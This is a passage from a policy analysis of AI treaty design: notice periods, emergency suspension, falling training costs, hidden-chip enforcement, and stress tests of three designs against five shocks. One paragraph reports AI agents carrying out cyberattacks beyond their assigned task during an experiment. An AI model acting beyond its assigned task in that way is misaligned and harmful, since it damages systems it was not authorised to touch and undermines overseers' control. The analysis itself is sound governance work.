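Power shortages or the treaty itself would probably slow the growth, so the last two figures are not forecasts. But even at half that pace, doubling every 18 months, sales would grow tenfold over a five-year term.

### The notice period

Finke arrives at four months by imagining that an outsider which was far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the treaty by the time the outsider can start training. This gives

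longest safe notice = outsider's building time − time before members find out

The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and the fastest current plan for a one-gigawatt site takes 12. If members discover a four-month build on the first day, the notice period can be at most four months. If they discover it a month late, the limit falls to three. For a 12-month gigawatt build discovered after two months, the limit is ten. Finke's figure therefore assumes fast construction, which is pessimistic, and prompt detection, which is optimistic.

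The calculation also assumes a limit close to the size of today's frontier runs. Under Scher and colleagues' much lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider could break it in 39 days with 750 rented H100s, without building anything, so no practical notice period would be short enough.

A long notice period slows down a member that wants to leave the treaty and race. With four months' notice and a data centre already running, the member could finish a 100-day training run about seven months after announcing its exit. With two years' notice it would need 27 months, and the others would have more time to change its mind or catch up. But a longer period helps less if the treaty limits only training, because the member can spend the time building data centres. Japan could not use its notice period to start battleships, which took years to build, because the 1930 London treaty had extended the ban on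 building new ones to the end of 1936 for the three largest navies. An AI treaty could similarly freeze construction of new data centres in any state that has given notice.

A long notice period also lets a later government reverse a decision to leave. In July 2020 the first Trump administration gave a year's notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, and President Biden cancelled it in January 2021. With four months' notice, the United States would have been out by November, before Biden took office. Most organisations require six months to a year's notice, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. Members can also use that time to bargain. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and withdrew its notice before the waiting period ended.

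National law can delay an exit further. American presidents have withdrawn the country from treaties without asking Congress, but a law passed in December 2023 forbids a president to withdraw from NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. An AI treaty could require each member to pass a similar law before joining, though nobody has tested in court whether the NATO law would stop a president determined to leave.

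A year or more of notice is probably better for ordinary exits, with a faster procedure for the emergency that worries Finke. The treaty could also end for all members when one leaves, as in 1936, so that the departing state gets no head start. But in a large body this would let any small member end the agreement, so only exits by the leading states should have that effect.

### Reasons for leaving

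Several arms treaties let a member leave only if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and require it to say what those events were. In practice, the member judges for itself whether that condition is met. The United States gave notice under the ABM Treaty in December 2001, citing threats from terrorists and hostile states, and left six months later. Russia objected but could not prevent it. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, changed its mind just before the notice ran out, and left in 2003. Many states do not recognise that exit, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

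A duty to give reasons is still worth including because it is a small burden and lets the other members respond to those reasons. It would have more effect if the reason also determined the length of notice. For example, a state that claimed an outsider was catching up could leave in four months if the body's inspectors confirmed the claim, but would otherwise have to wait the full year.

### Emergency suspension

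The Washington treaty's escape clause let a member at war suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended if it believed the war affected its naval security. The other members would then consult, and if they could not agree on changes, each of them could suspend too. After the war, all the members had to meet again. The member at war decided for itself whether the emergency was serious enough, whereas at the International Energy Agency the staff decide.

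The London treaties of the 1930s had a narrower clause, which let a member exceed the limits if a country outside the agreement built ships that threatened it. The member had to tell the others first, and they could then do the same. Britain, France and the United States used the clause in 1938 to raise the limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, because Japan would not say what it was building. They kept exchanging information and still had a limit, but the war soon made it irrelevant.

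The EU's temporary state aid rules also kept the requirement for Commission approval but loosened the criteria. An AI body could similarly keep its inspectors at work during a suspension.

A navy can scrap a battleship when an emergency ends, but nobody can be sure of deleting every copy of a trained model, so even a six-month suspension of a training limit would have permanent effects. The clause should first relax rules that members can restore later, such as limits on how many chips a site may run or what existing models may do. If members also need to suspend the training limit, the treaty could cap new runs at the size of the outsider's largest run.

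### Scheduled review

Regular reviews reduce the need for emergency clauses. The Washington treaty called for one conference on new technology, eight years after the treaty took effect, and any change needed the consent of all five members. Parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone review its controls at least every four years. A two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits bind everyone six months after official notification. No state has ever left the protocol, although its success also owes much to the substitutes industry found.

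An AI treaty would need reviews at least once a year. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition change its FLOP thresholds after the agreement takes effect. The treaty should limit the size of these changes, because a state that joined under one threshold may leave if other members can cut it tenfold the next year.

### Obligations that outlast membership

Some treaties continue to bind a state after it leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty, which European and former Soviet states signed from 1994 to protect foreign investors in energy, lets a member leave with a year's notice. But foreign investments made before the exit keep their protection for another 20 years, and the investors can take the state to arbitration.

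Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in January 2016, but the treaty's 20-year clause still protected existing investments. In 2017 a British oil company, Rockhopper, brought a claim against Italy for refusing it permission to drill near the coast. Arbitrators awarded Rockhopper about €190 million in 2022, though another panel annulled the award in 2025.

The clause did not stop members from leaving. France, Germany and Poland left in December 2023, and Britain, Spain, the Netherlands and the EU itself followed in 2025. They thought the treaty protected fossil fuels at the expense of climate policy. The clause may have delayed some of these exits. The European Commission at first preferred to reform the treaty, partly because the old protections would stay in force for two decades after an exit. EU governments have since agreed that the clause does not apply to claims by EU investors against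 EU states, which weakens it further.

Companies with money at stake enforce the Energy Charter Treaty's clause, but nobody has a similar claim against a state that trains a forbidden model. An AI body would do better to attach obligations that outlast membership to goods a member received through the treaty. For instance, chips a state imported under the treaty could remain open to inspection after it left, and suppliers could stop repairs and software updates if it refused inspection. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, so extending the obligation to 20 years would add little. This approach would not work against a state that makes its own chips.

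### When to relax the limits

A treaty that holds back AI until it is safer needs a way to decide when that has happened. Finke rates the possible conditions on four qualities, in order of importance: how accurately they track the danger, how much freedom they leave governments, how easily members can verify them, and whether they have worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition for relaxing limits | Accuracy | Freedom for governments | Ease of verification | Precedent |
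|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |

These ratings are Finke's own judgements. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could exploit a rule about incidents by causing one on purpose, even though the rule looks easy to apply. Incidents with today's models also reveal little about the models that the treaty forbids. If lifting the limits depended on a joint project that had to include a particular state, that state could keep them in place by staying out.

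Safety tests are the most accurate basis for deciding when to relax a treaty's limits, but they can make a system look safer than it is. Finke describes an AI system whose testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers to ten test questions, and none of them succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had relaxed its limits after the first test, it would have done so too soon.

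Nobody can yet write a reliable condition, so Finke would apply the limits for five years while a new organisation proposes conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The members would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The 1985 ozone convention also left the details for later, but it imposed no limits in the meantime.

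This is a sensible way to start without settling the hardest question, but the deadline favours any state that wants the limits to end. If an extension needs everyone's consent, that state can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the limits to expire. If the limits instead stayed in force until members agreed to relax them, a state that wanted to keep them could block any change, and governments would be less willing to sign.

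As a compromise, the limit could rise slowly whenever members were deadlocked. If it started at 10²⁵ FLOP and doubled each year, it would reach 3.2 × 10²⁶ after five years, a little less than a run on 100,000 H100s for 100 days. With better algorithms, a run of that size would produce a more capable model than it would today, so even this slow rise could be too fast.

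## Testing the designs against shocks

Clauses on review, suspension and exit matter most when something sudden happens, and a designer can try them out on paper first. Five shocks cover most of what could go wrong for an AI body: a fall in AI share prices and financing, a serious AI incident, much cheaper training, a change of government in a leading state, and a non-member that catches up. For each shock, the designer should:

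1. Name the member that would most want to escape the rules, and estimate what it would gain.
2. Check whether that member could stop the body by itself, whether with a veto, by withholding money or chips, or by ignoring an order.
3. Compare the time the body needs to respond with the time that member needs to get ahead.

A design survives a shock if, a year later, the body can still make its largest member do something that member dislikes, which is harder than continuing to hold meetings.

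The chances in this table are judgements about the first five years of a body that starts work in 2028. None of the past cases is a close match.

| Shock | Chance within five years | Effect on demand for authority | Closest past case | First sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in share prices and financing | More likely than not | Lowers it, unless companies want help with a glut | European steel after 1974 | Lenders turn down data centre deals |
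| Serious AI incident | More likely than not | Raises it, but first for national action | Discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 | A government investigates alone and shares nothing |
| Much cheaper training | Nearly certain, at an unknown pace | Raises the need but weakens the means | Heavy cruisers under the Washington Naval Treaty | Many developers report runs just below the limit |
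| Change of government | Nearly certain in the United States | Could go either way | American exits from UNESCO | The member pays late and leaves its seat empty |
| Non-member catching up | Likely if China is outside, otherwise less so | Lowers support for limits on members, raises it for action against outsiders | The higher battleship limit of 1938 | An outsider starts building a large site |

### A fall in share prices and financing

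In October 2026 the IMF listed an AI-driven market correction as one of three main risks to financial stability, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026). The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that the big cloud companies now account for 10% of the world's investment-grade bond issuance, up from less than 1% in 2024, and that the IMF saw "growing evidence" that AI may not need as much investment.

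In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. For example, Nvidia backs the obligations of other companies in its supply chain. The big cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, exceed $4 trillion. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost about $4 trillion in market value in one week of November, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. They then recovered part of the loss, and other markets suffered little.

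Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that some private credit funds have become choosier about which data centre deals they finance. This may be the first sign of trouble, but lenders in a healthy market are choosy too. None of these official warnings includes a probability. The judgement in the table is based more on the history of the railway and internet booms, which both ended in crashes.

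A crash would probably lower the demand for limits. Ministers would be trying to save jobs and pensions, and a company in trouble would blame its problems on not getting a permit. AI companies with idle data centres might ask for quotas, as European steelmakers did, but they would want the quotas lifted once customers returned.

A crash would also spread chips among new owners. If developers holding a tenth of the world's compute in May 2026 had gone bankrupt, their creditors would have had about 2 million H100-equivalents to sell, more than the highest estimate of how many smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. A body funded by a levy on AI spending would lose income just when it had to track those chips, so its founders should let it build up a reserve.

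### A serious incident

AI agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an experiment involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to The Indian Express. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to a brief OpenAI report on a breach of the company's research infrastructure on 19 July, during an evaluation. It is unclear whether the two events are connected.

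The Hugging Face attacks strengthened support for slowing down among industry leaders. Amodei cited the attacks and AI's growing role in building its successors as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is an executive's forecast, but Altman agreed with him about pacing development, and 1,171 employees of frontier companies had signed the July letter. Concern is also common among the public, according to an October AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wants more international cooperation on testing models, especially with China.

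Much of this support does not extend to an international authority. Amodei would first put outside evaluators inside each company, then have companies in democracies agree on common limits, and only then try to include authoritarian governments. He does not want American companies to slow down while Chinese ones are free to continue.

A worse incident would probably increase support for an authority, but a body could use that support only if it already had the necessary powers. The Security Council could bind every state within 17 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001 because the UN Charter already gave it that power, whereas the IAEA needed six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme to produce a stronger inspection protocol. An AI treaty should therefore give inspectors a standing right to secure a developer's records within a day or two of an incident, so that the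 government concerned cannot decide what everyone else learns.

### How cheaper training erodes a limit

Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained to be an assistant. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from OpenAI, reports this loss for the company's models, measured on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which is equivalent to choosing the next token (a word or part of one) from e^0.99, or about 2.7, equally likely options. A model that produced major mathematical results scored about 0.76, or about 2.1 options.

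Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace but less than five months at the new one, so if members reviewed their limits once a year, the whole drop could happen between two reviews.

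A faster fall in loss does not prove that training has become more efficient, since a developer can also lower the loss by using more chips. OpenAI attributes the faster fall to long-term investments in both research and compute. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw suspects a one-off jump, in which OpenAI applied two years of delayed research to compute it had not been fully using. Two indices of model capabilities also show no matching break in the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). But METR's separate investigation of Anthropic found abilities improving about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

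A public contest to train one small language model as fast as possible gives more direct evidence on the compute needed for training. Since May 2024, the training time on standard hardware has dropped from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is a five- to sixfold speedup per year over roughly two years. Large models may not benefit as much, because some tricks work only at a small scale.

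Suppose, more cautiously, that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take

10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP after t years

The next table shows how many H100s could do the work in 100 days, at 40% of full speed as before:

| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
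| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 120 |

After three years, the ability would need about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the rents assumed earlier, the cost of the run would fall from $140–210 million to $5–8 million. If the treaty's limit had stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP, a lawful run could then match what a run of 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP can do today. Even Scher and colleagues' ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would stop covering this ability after a little over four years.

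It would be safer to have the limit fall automatically each year, unless a large majority voted to stop it, than to require a vote for each cut, because some members would want that vote to fail. The International Energy Agency's emergency measures work similarly, taking effect unless a large majority votes to stop them.

They could also limit results instead of FLOP. OpenAI proposes common limits based on loss and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Anthropic's chief scientist replied by publishing his company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that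 loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so a limit based on loss alone would have missed nearly all the progress between them. A treaty would need to combine loss with tests of finished models.

### The enforcement breaking point

Lowering the FLOP limit brings smaller sites under the rule, and inspectors have to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the level at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point", which they express in FLOP or an equivalent measure. They divide enforcement into three jobs:

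- Stopping misuse of chips at monitored sites should keep working as the limit falls, because inspectors watch each chip and can cut the power if in doubt.
- Bringing new chips under control should also keep working for now, because so few companies make them.
- Finding hidden chips fails first, at sites smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a modest building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has chillers that look like those of a hotel or hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records also become less useful as sites shrink, because a container of chips uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those.

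In the table of falling compute needs, the 100-day run drops below 10,000 H100s after about a year. If needs only halved each year, this would take about 18 months. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. At the table's rate, a 100-day run of that size would drop below 10,000 H100s after about three years. A cheat could already break a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP with fewer than 10,000 hidden H100s, and could break a limit of 10²⁶ with 10,000 by running them for about 290 days.

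The 10,000 figure is uncertain. It comes from one open study, in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But a government actively hiding a site might conceal even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be difficult. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner, and perhaps a million remain unaccounted for even after allowing for others that could be traced.

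The most useful clause therefore starts a chip register before any limit takes effect. If every new chip goes into the register, the hidden stock can only shrink, and inspectors need to search for old chips only once. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal obstacles and what governments would do after finding a hidden site, and either could make the body fail before the technical limits did.

### A change of government

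Donald Trump cannot run for president again, so someone else will take office in January 2029. A treaty that took effect at the start of 2028 would have about a year to prove useful before then. China has no set date for a change of leader, so one could come with much less warning.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. It also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The result is fairly good evidence that national rules are coming, but weak evidence that American voters want an international authority.

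If Congress passed limits on American companies alongside a treaty, those limits would still apply after a president left the treaty, until Congress repealed them. A president cannot revoke a statute, but can revoke an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's reporting order for large computing clusters after less than 15 months. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with American limits and extending them abroad later. One of its options would make each company use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and, for example, 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving 5% for everything else.

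### A non-member catching up

If China stays outside the body, this shock could come within months, since Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would need about six months to catch up with a paused United States. If both countries join, the rest of the world has less than a fifth of the compute, so a rival would probably take longer to appear. Cheaper training shortens that time. An outsider can also build on models that anyone can download. The Bank of England singled out the growing abilities of these models in November.

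A pause would also slow outsiders a little. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and less worth stealing. Amodei would add stricter controls on chips and chipmaking machines. He thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave both countries more room to negotiate. But a wider lead would also make China less willing to negotiate, as in Roussel and colleagues' model.

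A clause that lets members match a non-member's largest training run, like the one the naval powers used in 1938, should apply only after inspectors have confirmed the run. Otherwise any member that wanted to race could use a rumour to invoke the clause.

### Three designs under the five shocks

The next table applies the test to three designs: a standards body with market penalties, like Trager's; a treaty agency with inspectors and a voting board; and a compute cap that the United States and China agree on and check between themselves. Every verdict is a judgement, but those on cheaper training rest on the most measurement and those on financing on the least.

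| Shock | Standards body with market penalties | Treaty agency with inspectors | US-China compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in financing | Weakened: penalties hurt more, so members hesitate to use them | Weakened: members cut its budget and ask for exemptions | Survives: companies have less money to exceed the cap |
| Serious incident | Survives: it can tighten standards quickly, but members must enforce them | Stronger, if it may investigate at once | Stronger if both see the same danger, but fails if each blames the other |
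| Cheaper training | Survives, if its standards refer to abilities and not FLOP | Weakened, and fails once forbidden runs fit in sites it cannot find | Fails early: other countries can afford the run |
| Change of government | Weakened: a member can stop cooperating without leaving | Fails if the United States leaves with most of the compute | Fails if either leaves |
| Non-member catching up | Survives against a chip importer, but not against a state that makes its own | Weakened: members demand higher limits | Fails, unless both act against the outsider |

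The standards body does best, largely because it requires the least of its members. It should add a rule that a flag takes effect unless a large majority votes it down, so that members cannot protect a friend by staying silent. If a penalty depends on American banks or on suppliers that rely on American protection, no clause would make it hurt the United States.

The treaty agency would gain most from the early register, a financial reserve and a limit that falls automatically. Together these might give it several more years. They would not help once someone could do a dangerous training run with only a container of chips bought before the register began. The agency would then have to control research or the use of finished models, which is a different and more intrusive job.

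The best additions to the two-country cap are a joint procedure for investigating incidents and a clause that lets the members match an outsider. A freeze on new data centres during the notice period would reduce the reward for leaving. But no clause can hold the deal together once one member no longer wants it, because neither member would lose a third party's cooperation by leaving.

Surviving each shock separately is not enough. A body with an 80% chance of surviving each of the five would have only a 33% chance of surviving them all, if the chances were independent:

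0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

For an even chance it would need 87% each time. But the shocks are unlikely to be independent. If developers suddenly needed far fewer chips, investors might conclude that companies had built too many data centres, which is close to what the IMF warned about in October. Share prices would fall, bankrupt companies would sell their chips cheaply, and an outsider could buy enough for a training run, which would now need far fewer. A designer should therefore also test for cheaper training, a crash and a new rival in the same year. The standards body might survive by testing whatever models the outsider tried to sell. The agency's survival would depend on how many of those chips were already in its register, and the two-country cap would probably end.
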